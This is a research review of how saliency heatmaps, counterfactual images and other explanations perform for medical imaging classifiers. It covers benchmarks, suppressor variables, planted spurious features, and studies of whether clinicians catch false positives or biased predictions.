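*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined the abnormalities on a test set of 668 chest X-rays, and the researchers treated these outlines as the truth. Three other radiologists outlined the same abnormalities as a human benchmark. The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping only its brighter parts. They then measured how much the heatmap outlines overlapped the true ones, and how often a heatmap's brightest point fell inside the true outline (the hit rate).

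Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heatmap methods, but on average its overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% lower. Heatmaps could be poor even when the network classified well. The network recognised implanted devices with an AUC of 0.97, but the heatmap's brightest point was on the device in only 36% of cases.

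These scores exclude normal scans. For each abnormality, Saporta and colleagues used only films on which the radiologists had outlined it and the heatmap method had produced an outline. They left out the "no finding" label because it has no location.

The researchers did use the full test set to check whether heatmaps are better when the model is more confident. They blanked any heatmap if the model's confidence was below a chosen level. Overlap rose with confidence, but the correlation was weak (0.285). False positives could count here, since a heatmap for an absent abnormality has an overlap of zero. But the analysis contains only 2,365 of the 6,680 possible pairs of film and abnormality. It probably left out pairs where neither the radiologists nor the software had outlined anything, because the overlap is then zero divided by zero. The researchers saw little point in calculating the hit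 rate on the full set, because every heatmap has a brightest point and every normal film would count as a miss.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) averaged the outlines of all the collapsed lungs in their training and validation sets and used the result as the heatmap for every test film. It located collapsed lungs about as well as Grad-CAM and better than four of the eight methods they tested. For pneumonia, an average of this kind beat seven of the eight. The average map is the same for healthy and sick patients, so these results suggest that a heatmap can get a good location score merely by being bright where the disease usually occurs.

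Arun and colleagues also replaced the networks' trained weights with random ones. Grad-CAM's maps changed substantially, as they should, but the maps from XRAI, the method that had located disease best, changed too little to pass the test.

Two studies of other kinds of image did look at negative results. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) found that when the model detected no nodule, the heatmaps highlighted the border of the ultrasound image, whether there was no nodule or the model had missed one. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model was not focusing on anything inside the image. That may be true, but because the pattern is the same in both cases, the heatmap cannot help a doctor tell a healthy thyroid from a missed nodule.

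In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025), the software wrongly called 22 tissue slides benign, most of which contained only tiny, ambiguous spots. Its attention maps, which show how much weight the model gave each piece of tissue, still marked the suspicious areas. A pathologist could use such marks to catch missed cancers if the maps of truly benign slides look different. However, *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* altered patches of tissue in slides and found that attention maps often highlight regions with no direct effect on the model's answer.

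### Why absence is harder to explain

Better processing can remove a misleading spot from a heatmap, but it does not show a doctor why the model classified the scan as "no tumour". No single healthy region can justify that result, because a tumour could be elsewhere.

Many explanation tools work by hiding parts of an image, which is poorly suited to explaining why a model found nothing. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes one such tool, ReX, which divides a scan into four parts, covers them in every combination and has the model classify each altered copy. ReX gives a higher rank to parts that are enough to keep the answer at "tumour", then divides them further to narrow down the location. Covering part of a normal brain scan does not usually create a tumour, so the answer stays "no tumour" whatever ReX hides, and no part stands out.

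Some regions of a healthy scan can matter more than others, because tumours are more common in some places and a normal scan may contain a region that looks suspicious. Chockler and Halpern's claim that every pixel of a healthy scan matters equally is therefore too strong if taken literally. Two of their own proposals depend on these differences between regions.

One proposal is to adjust how certain the explanation must be. Let β be the lowest acceptable probability that the answer stays "no tumour" when the explanation's pixels are held fixed. Suppose that among patients with a suspected tumour, 20% have one at site A, 10% at site B, 5% at site C, and the rest have none. Copying the healthy scan's pixels at site A into every patient's scan would remove the tumours there, and an accurate classifier would then answer "no tumour" for 85% of the patients. Copying site B as well raises this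 to 95%, and copying all three sites raises it to 100%. A β of 0.85 therefore gives an explanation that covers only A, the most suspicious site, while a β close to 1 requires all three. Chockler and Halpern also suggest getting a similar result by painting everything except the suspicious regions a neutral colour before looking for an explanation.

Another proposal uses medical knowledge about tumour size. If no tumour of interest is smaller than a certain width, an explanation of a healthy scan need only show healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them. For example, if the smallest tumour were a disc 10 mm across, a square grid with points 7 mm apart would always have at least one point inside it. A brain slice 140 mm square would need about 400 such points, or about 2% of its pixels at one pixel per millimetre.

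The net has two weaknesses. A single pixel can rarely rule out a tumour, since tumours and healthy tissue can be equally bright. And even a perfect net would explain why the brain is healthy, not why the model called it healthy, since the same net could be drawn for a classifier that always answered "no tumour".

*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) implements the idea in a tool called nito. The tool prepares an explanation template in advance from the model and a dataset, then projects the template onto each new scan. This makes it quick, and it works with commercial software whose inner workings are secret. But because nito does most of its work before it receives the patient's scan, the explanation may reveal little about that patient.

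### Showing the evidence against a disease

A different approach is to build a classifier that looks for evidence against each possible answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SCOUTER*, designed a network with a separate attention map for every category. The score for a category is

score = e × the sum over all positions of (attention × feature strength)

where attention and feature strength are never negative, and the designer sets e to +1 or −1. With e = +1, the correct category needs the highest score, so the network learns to pay attention to evidence for it. With e = −1, no score can be above zero. The correct category then needs a score close to zero, which means almost no attention, and each wrong category needs attention somewhere to push its score down.

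For example, the scores for a healthy eye might be −0.1 for "normal" and −4.0 for "glaucoma", a disease that damages the optic nerve. The usual conversion into probabilities gives "normal" about 98%. The attention map for "glaucoma", which is part of the model's calculation, then marks the features that count against the disease.

Li and colleagues tested this on a public set of eye photographs. The version with e = −1 had an accuracy of 99.5%, compared with 98.6% for an ordinary classifier. Doctors confirmed that the marked regions, which lay on blood vessels in the optic disc, whose shape changes in glaucoma, made clinical sense. However, the example printed in the paper is an eye with glaucoma, so its negative map shows why the eye is not normal. For a false positive or a healthy patient, the doctor would need a map showing why the eye does not have glaucoma.

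Glaucoma also suits the method because it affects a known place, the optic disc, so a healthy disc is direct evidence against the disease. A healthy patch of brain is only weak evidence against a tumour, since most of the brain looks healthy in people with a tumour too. SCOUTER can penalise large marked areas, which helps to pinpoint a symptom, but explaining the absence of a tumour may require marking most of the brain. SCOUTER also replaces the final part of the classifier and needs training, so a hospital can't add it to an existing product.

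### Editing a normal scan until the answer changes

Earlier methods for making counterfactual images mostly used a second neural network to paint the disease into the scan. The result can look realistic, but an odd feature in it may come from the painting network and not from the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, from September 2026, avoids the second network. It proceeds as follows:

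1. It searches a collection of scans that the classifier calls diseased for the one most similar to the normal scan.
2. It looks up the smallest set of pixels that ReX found sufficient for the answer "tumour" on that diseased scan, and lists their brightness values.
3. It marks a small rectangle on the normal scan, at the position that those pixels had on the diseased scan. A doctor can choose another position.
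4. It moves the brightness of the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the listed values, and has the classifier judge the image after each step.
5. If the answer does not change before the image differs too much from the original, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the answer changes, it smooths the edges.

The researchers tried this on 560 brain images and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had classified as negative. The method changed the result to positive for 85% of the brain images while keeping visible changes within a set limit. It did the same for 67% of the skin images, with a looser limit.

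Two methods that use a second network also reversed many answers, but they needed larger changes to the images. One of them produced images that resembled each other much more than the originals did, apparently because it had learned a standard edit that worked on almost any scan. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the skin images, these methods reversed more answers than the new one. This is a weak advantage, because replacing enough of an image can change the answer.

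All the brain images came from 110 patients with a tumour. A negative image was either a slice that did not contain the tumour or one in which the classifier had overlooked it. The test included no healthy person's brain, so the 85% figure may not apply to healthy people.

If the smallest edit that reverses the classifier's answer looks like a tumour to a radiologist, this is some evidence that the classifier relies on the right features. If a faint smudge is enough to reverse the answer, the classifier will probably raise false alarms on normal scans that contain a similar smudge. However, an edit shows only one way to reverse the answer, and the method limits the search to brightness values from earlier explanations. The researchers do not yet know whether doctors can use the images to check a model.

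For a false positive, the edit has to go the other way and remove whatever made the classifier call the scan diseased. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020) describes two networks trained for this kind of edit. One fills gaps in mammograms with healthy-looking tissue, and the other finds the smallest region that, once filled this way, makes the classifier call the image healthy. The method located 45% of the outlined masses, compared with at most 28% for Grad-CAM. On a false positive, it could isolate the clip or calcium deposit responsible, but the researchers measured its accuracy only on masses.

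### Features that help although they are unrelated to disease

Even if a heatmap correctly marks a region that the model uses, the region may have nothing to do with the disease, and the model may still be right to use it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse an example that Stefan Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. A model receives two measurements:

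x₁ = disease + noise

x₂ = noise

The disease term is 1 if the patient is ill and −1 if not. The noise is the same in both measurements. In an X-ray, x₁ might be the brightness of a spot in the lung, which depends on both disease and exposure, and x₂ the brightness of an empty corner of the film, which depends only on exposure.

| Patient | Noise | Spot (x₁) | Corner (x₂) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
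| Ill | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ill | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Healthy | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Healthy | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The spot's brightness doesn't separate the two groups by itself, because the spot is brighter in one of the healthy patients than in one of the ill ones. The corner has the same values in both groups, so it is useless on its own. But subtracting the corner from the spot (x₁ − x₂) cancels the noise and classifies every patient correctly. The best model therefore gives the corner as much weight as the spot. Statisticians call a measurement like x₂ a suppressor variable.

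Real measurements would share only part of their noise. Wilming and colleagues derive the best weights for that case too. If the noise in each measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in one has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in the other, the best model uses x₁ − 0.8x₂. Its false-positive rate is 4.8%, compared with 15.9% for the best model that uses only the spot. A developer who forced the model to ignore the irrelevant corner would therefore more than triple the false positives.

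Many explanation methods mark the suppressor as important, including plain gradients, LIME, SHAP and tests that delete or shuffle a feature and measure the loss of accuracy. Looking only at the feature marked most important does not help, because the suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the real sign of disease. Counterfactuals have the same problem. For the first patient in the table, the smallest change that brings the model to the point of reversing its answer lowers the spot from 4 to 3.5 and raises the corner from 3 to 3.5, so half of the edit is in a place unrelated to the disease.

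Some methods correctly give the suppressor no importance. One calculates how strongly each feature varies with the model's output across the training data. In the example, the corner does not vary with x₁ − x₂. Methods like this need the training data as well as the model, and a hospital that buys a finished product usually does not have it.

The example is deliberately simple, with two measurements and a linear model, and real suppressors will seldom be completely unrelated to the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same behaviour in simulations with more features, but says the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate. Nobody has shown how often medical classifiers use suppressors. Exposure, body size and patient position are plausible suppressors because they all change how an X-ray looks.

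A suppressor that helps at one hospital can do harm at another. If another hospital's X-ray machines produced noise in the corner that was unrelated to the noise in the spot, x₁ − 0.8x₂ would add noise instead of removing it. The false-positive rate would rise from 4.8% to about 22%, higher than if the model had never used the corner.

### How to read a highlight in an irrelevant place

Suppose a heatmap for "pneumonia" is brightest over the hospital label on a normal X-ray. If the model's score was 2%, the label can have done little to raise it, however bright the highlight. If the score was 90%, the film is a false positive and the label is a plausible cause, but a coarse heatmap cannot separate the label from the tissue beside it. Saporta and colleagues point out that a misplaced highlight may come from the model, the heatmap method or both, and that they could not determine which from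 their benchmark.

If a developer removes the label and the score falls, that shows the model uses the label, but not that it has learned a shortcut, because removing a suppressor changes the score too. In the training data, a label that works as a shortcut is more common on films with pneumonia than on films without it, while a pure suppressor is equally common on both. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods that mark suppressors as important cannot answer questions about confounding, the kind of misleading association that creates shortcuts.

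A heatmap with nothing suspicious on it does not show that the model ignores spurious cues. In the skin classifier that Nauta and colleagues tested, a coloured sticker beside the mole lowers the score for "malignant". Grad-CAM sets negative contributions to zero, so its map for "malignant" could leave the sticker blank in images where the sticker causes the model to miss a cancer.

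## Whether explanations expose a false positive

A coloured sticker beside a mole can make a model miss a cancer without showing up on the heatmap. False positives ought to be easier to catch. If a model reports pneumonia because of a hospital label and the heatmap marks the label, anyone who looks at the heatmap could see that something is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers have tested whether explanations expose such errors, both with people deciding whether a model is fit for use and with clinicians diagnosing a patient.

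### A hospital tag that some networks use and others ignore

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary network has learned, which makes it hard to say whether a heatmap is right. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem by planting spurious features in the training images. They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages, from infancy to post-puberty. For some networks, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the training X-rays from the pre-puberty stage. For others, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background. They repeated this with knee X-rays, which the networks graded for arthritis, and with photographs of dogs.

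To check whether a network really used the tag, the researchers took films without a tag that the network had assigned to other stages, added the tag and ran the network again. The spurious score is the share of these films that switched to "pre-puberty":

spurious score = P("pre-puberty" with the tag, given another answer without it)

If the tag changes the answer for 90 of 100 films, the score is 0.90. If the first answers were mostly right, nearly all of those 90 are new false positives for "pre-puberty". A network counted as reliant on the tag if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its scores for all three planted features were below 0.1.

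The researchers then made heatmaps for both kinds of network and calculated how similar they were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Measure | Heatmap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Reliant network, film with tag | An ideal heatmap that marks only the tag |
| Cause for concern | Reliant network, film without tag | Clean network, same film |
| False alarm | Clean network, film with tag | Reliant network, same film |
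| False alarm against the ideal | Clean network, film with tag | An ideal heatmap that marks only the tag |

A good heatmap method should score high on the first measure and low on the other three. The "cause for concern" measure covers the case of a developer who does not know about the tag and looks only at films without one. If the heatmaps from the network that relies on the tag look just like those from a clean network, the developer will see no sign of the problem.

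The four methods they tested all start from the gradient of the network's output for each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative values as it works back through the network. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
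|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network relied on it. But the last row shows that they also resembled the ideal tag heatmap when the network ignored the tag, with scores above 0.4 for every method. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for networks that used the tag and 0.48 for those that didn't. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for those that used it (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little reason to conclude that the network relied on it.

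Guided Backprop had the highest detection score but also the most false alarms. Earlier work had shown that methods of this type produce much the same picture regardless of what the network's later layers have learned. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that always highlights edges will highlight it.

The "cause for concern" scores are harder to interpret. For three of the methods they are below 0.4, so the two kinds of network produced rather different heatmaps on films without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. A developer usually has no clean network for comparison, and two clean networks might differ just as much because training starts from random weights.

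Blur was the hardest feature to detect. Even when a hand X-ray contained the blur and the network relied on it, detection scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. A blurred background has no outline for a heatmap to highlight.

The researchers also tested two explanation methods that are not heatmaps. TCAV measures how sensitive a network's answer is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, and it rarely raised false alarms. But when they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the networks that relied on the tag or stripes looked like clean ones. The other method ranks the training images by their influence on an answer. It brought up films with tags only when the researchers asked about a film with a tag.

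Both methods can therefore confirm a suspicion, but somebody has to have it first. This may matter less for features that are easy to see and appear in many images, because a developer who looks at enough heatmaps for positive calls may come across them, as John Zech did with the word "PORTABLE". A rare feature or a blur would be much easier to miss.

### What image similarity can and cannot show

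All these scores use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window and averages the results. For one window,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁) × (2σ₁₂ + c₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)

where μ is the average brightness in each image, σ² the variance, σ₁₂ the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They justify this by pointing out that unrelated images score close to zero.

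Heatmaps made of pure noise can score almost the same as perfect heatmaps on measures used to evaluate explanations. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this with artificial heatmaps. For known-signal detection, noise scored 0.965 and a perfect heatmap scored 1.000. On the "cause for concern" and "false alarm" measures, noise and perfect heatmaps all scored between 0.990 and 0.996.

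The constants in the formula may be the reason. Take two unrelated patches of noise with the same average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The covariance is about zero and c₂ is usually 0.0009, so the result depends only on how strong the noise is:

strong noise (standard deviation 0.3): 0.0009 / (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.005

faint noise (standard deviation 0.01): 0.0009 / (0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.82

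Two faint heatmaps can therefore get a high score even if they have nothing in common. The ideal heatmap is blank everywhere except at the tag, so any heatmap that is nearly blank outside the tag gets credit for matching it there. A score of 0.56 does not mean that 56% of the highlighting lies on the tag.

The comparison between reliant and clean networks is more trustworthy than any single score, because the same scaling affects both. On hand X-rays, the difference in SSIM was between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on the method, so the heatmaps carried some information about whether a network used the tag. SSIM doesn't measure whether a person would notice that difference.

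### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to judge models using explanations. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with the subject. The models classified dog breeds, so the study did not test medical knowledge. Participants rated whether they would recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them that a model might rely on spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

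| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave the model that relied on a spurious signal a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanation methods is effective for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

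The table supports a slightly milder conclusion for heatmaps. Without a warning, people who saw no explanation gave both models a median rating of 4, while those who saw heatmaps gave the clean model a 4 and the reliant model a 3. The heatmaps apparently made them less sure about the reliant model, but not enough to reject it. But a median of whole-number ratings is a coarse measure. It is also noisy, since people who were warned but saw no explanation rated the reliant model higher than the clean one.

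Cardozo and colleagues dispute the claim that explanations cannot reveal an unknown feature. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted feature and 100 that did not, then generated explanations for all of them. In place of a human, a classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced an explanation. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

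The idea comes from information theory. If the two kinds of network are equally common and the loss is measured in bits, the lowest loss that any such classifier can reach is

loss = 1 − D

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same range of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers seldom get close enough to this limit, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

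The experiments used two collections of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The table gives the accuracy for Integrated Gradients heatmaps. "Unrelated images" neither contain the planted feature nor belong to the class it marks.

| Planted feature | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
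| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Surprisingly, the classifier was almost always right for unrelated images on 3dshapes, even though their heatmaps showed no sign of trouble that a person could recognise. The noise heatmaps that had scored well on the earlier measures got only 0.512 on this one, as they should.

This shows that heatmaps can contain information that people do not see, which is consistent with the results of the 200-person study. It does not give developers a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on the feature, and developers cannot produce such networks for a feature they do not know about. Cardozo and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each planted feature, so the scores do not show whether one trained on squares would recognise a network that relies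 on stripes.

### Radiologists and counterfactual images

Radiologists know what a collapsed lung looks like, so they might spot a bad explanation more easily than the people who judged the dog classifier. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested this on false positives. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, looked at 240 chest X-rays that a network had called positive for one of six findings. Half of these calls were false.

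The radiologists saw each film twice, once with three gradient heatmaps and once with a counterfactual image, shown as a short looping video in which the feature behind the network's prediction gradually disappeared. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. Ideally, they would give every true positive a 5 and every false positive a 1.

| | Change in confidence with the counterfactual | p |
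|---|---|---|
| True positives | +0.15 | 0.01 |
| False positives | +0.04 | 0.57 |

The counterfactuals made the radiologists slightly more confident in correct calls but no more suspicious of false ones. In a clinic this would help with few alerts, since about 94% of the films the software flagged in Sheffield were false positives.

Some results were better than the averages. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 on true positives and fell by 0.15 on false ones, though this may be partly chance because there were 20 true and 20 false positives per finding. The network sometimes mistook an implanted port for a mass, which was obvious in the video because the port shrank. One radiologist also concluded from the explanations that the network was using the chest drain to recognise a collapsed lung.

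Every reading in the study came with an explanation, so the results can show that counterfactuals were about as good as heatmaps at exposing false positives, but not whether either was better than no explanation.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased predictions

A larger experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), included this missing comparison. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was the cause.

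The participants saw two patients without any software and six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants, chosen at random, got heatmaps with the predictions.

One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. The researchers had trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps marked the bones, which lose density with age. Another model predicted heart failure in overweight people, and its heatmaps marked body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

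| | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy far more than the standard predictions raised it, and heatmaps did not clearly reduce the harm. Accuracy with the biased model was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have restored more than half of the lost accuracy or lowered it further.

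The heatmaps produced a gain of 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5 points with the standard one. If they had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model, but the two gains are too close to show that.

These heatmaps were also unusually good, because they correctly showed that the network was using features outside the lungs. In an example from the University of Michigan's article, the heatmap marks the bones on the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. In a real product, a heatmap may misidentify what the network used or mark a spot where a shortcut and a sign of disease overlap.

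Part of the problem may be that the participants did not expect this kind of error. Two thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The study's first author, Sarah Jabbour, says clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can judge it. A clinician who does not know that a heatmap shows what drove the prediction may ignore a highlight on a collarbone. Radiologists, who did not take part, might have done better.

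### False marks and the experience of the reader

Many commercial products give no explanation beyond an outline around the suspicious spot. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied how such outlines affect radiologists. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 20 scans, once with a commercial product and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the product had outlined something harmless, usually a loop or a normal widening of a blood vessel.

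Three readers from each group rated the 10 scans with a false mark. The table's figures come from those scans, except for specificity, which Kim and colleagues calculated from all the scans.

| | Less than a year in neuroradiology | General radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly no aneurysm", without software | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| "Certainly no aneurysm", with software | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
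| Follow-up MRI advised, without software | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Follow-up MRI advised, with software | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Specificity, without and with software | 81%, 66% | 70%, 79% | 88%, 94% |

False marks made the least experienced readers doubt vessels that they had confidently called healthy without the software. These readers advised more than twice as many follow-up scans with the software as without it. They also found every aneurysm with the software, compared with 69% without it. None of the changes in specificity is statistically significant, and each group had only three readers.

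The researchers had shown the readers five correct marks before the test to build their trust, which may have strengthened the effect. Legal concerns were another influence. Two of the radiologists said they would feel legally obliged to follow up a mark even if they doubted there was an aneurysm, and a better explanation would not change that.

Experience offers less protection in some other studies. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The results may differ from Munich's because an outline on an artery shows a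 neuroradiologist a specific spot, where they can recognise a harmless loop, while a rating for a whole mammogram doesn't show the reader where to check.

Radiologists reject some false marks. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with brittle bones. At least five radiologists disagreed with the software on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them, including 24 where the software had given a false positive. But this count leaves out any false positive that most of the radiologists accepted, so it can't show what share they caught.

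Checking also takes time. *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, from August 2026, tested coloured overlays that marked possible tumours and produced many false positives. The radiologists seemed to double-check both the marked and the unmarked areas, which slowed them down. In Munich, by contrast, all three groups read faster with the software.

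### What a heatmap adds to the model's call

Researchers can measure the heatmap's own effect only by showing it separately from the model's call. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. (Radiographers take X-rays and in some countries also help to interpret them.) The participants looked for injuries and other abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands, answering once unaided, again after seeing a heatmap, and a third time after seeing the model's call and its stated confidence. The researchers deliberately used a weak model, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

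| | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Normal examinations | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |
| Abnormal examinations | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap barely changed accuracy on normal examinations, so it neither exposed false positives nor caused many new ones. Where the model was wrong, accuracy fell slightly after the heatmap, but the fall was not statistically significant. A heatmap that exposed errors should have raised accuracy in these cases. On abnormal examinations, the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy.

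Two features of the design limit these results. Participants saw the heatmap before they knew the model's decision, so they could not judge whether the highlighted spot was a good reason for it. The first two columns show answers about single images, while the last shows answers about the whole examination after a second look at all the images, which may account for some of the improvement.

A study that showed neurosurgeons a heatmap after the model's prediction also found that the heatmap added little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with the model's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap raised accuracy to 88.5%, which is not a significant gain.

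Heatmaps did worse still in a survey of 33 physicians. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed them chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, boxes, written reports, chatbot conversations and combinations. Half of the diagnoses were wrong, and half of the participants trusted the wrong ones. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The physicians also found a diagnosis with a heatmap harder to understand than one without an explanation.

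The physicians liked a box combined with a written report best, but 32% of their diagnoses with it were false and another 20% partly false. Physicians can evidently prefer an explanation that doesn't protect them from errors. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per method, so differences between the films could account for it. Only about one in eight participants specialised in radiology.

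Readers who take a heatmap seriously can also reject a correct call. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) shows an ultrasound image of a cancer that eight readers had first called benign. The model correctly called it malignant, but seven of the eight thought its heatmap marked the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. This is a single case that the researchers picked out as an error, but heatmaps are often misplaced even when the model is right. Telling doctors to dismiss a call whenever the heatmap looks odd would therefore remove true positives along with false ones.

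### Other kinds of explanation

Explanations in words or with example images have had mixed results. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. Some explanations pointed to a spot on the film, while others gave more general reasoning, using similar images from earlier patients, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*. The type of explanation affected the physicians' accuracy and trust, even when they were not aware of it. That is a reason to measure what doctors do with an explanation and not just ask whether it helped.

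The format of a written explanation also affects whether radiologists follow wrong advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, who gave radiologists advice from a large language model. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

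*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports a more encouraging result. People without medical training interpreted radiology reports with the help of an AI. In some tasks, both the person's first answer and the AI's were wrong, and seeing the explanation for the AI's answer moved people towards the correct one, apparently by prompting them to think again. But they were reading text, so they could follow an argument and notice a gap, which a highlight on an X-ray doesn't allow.

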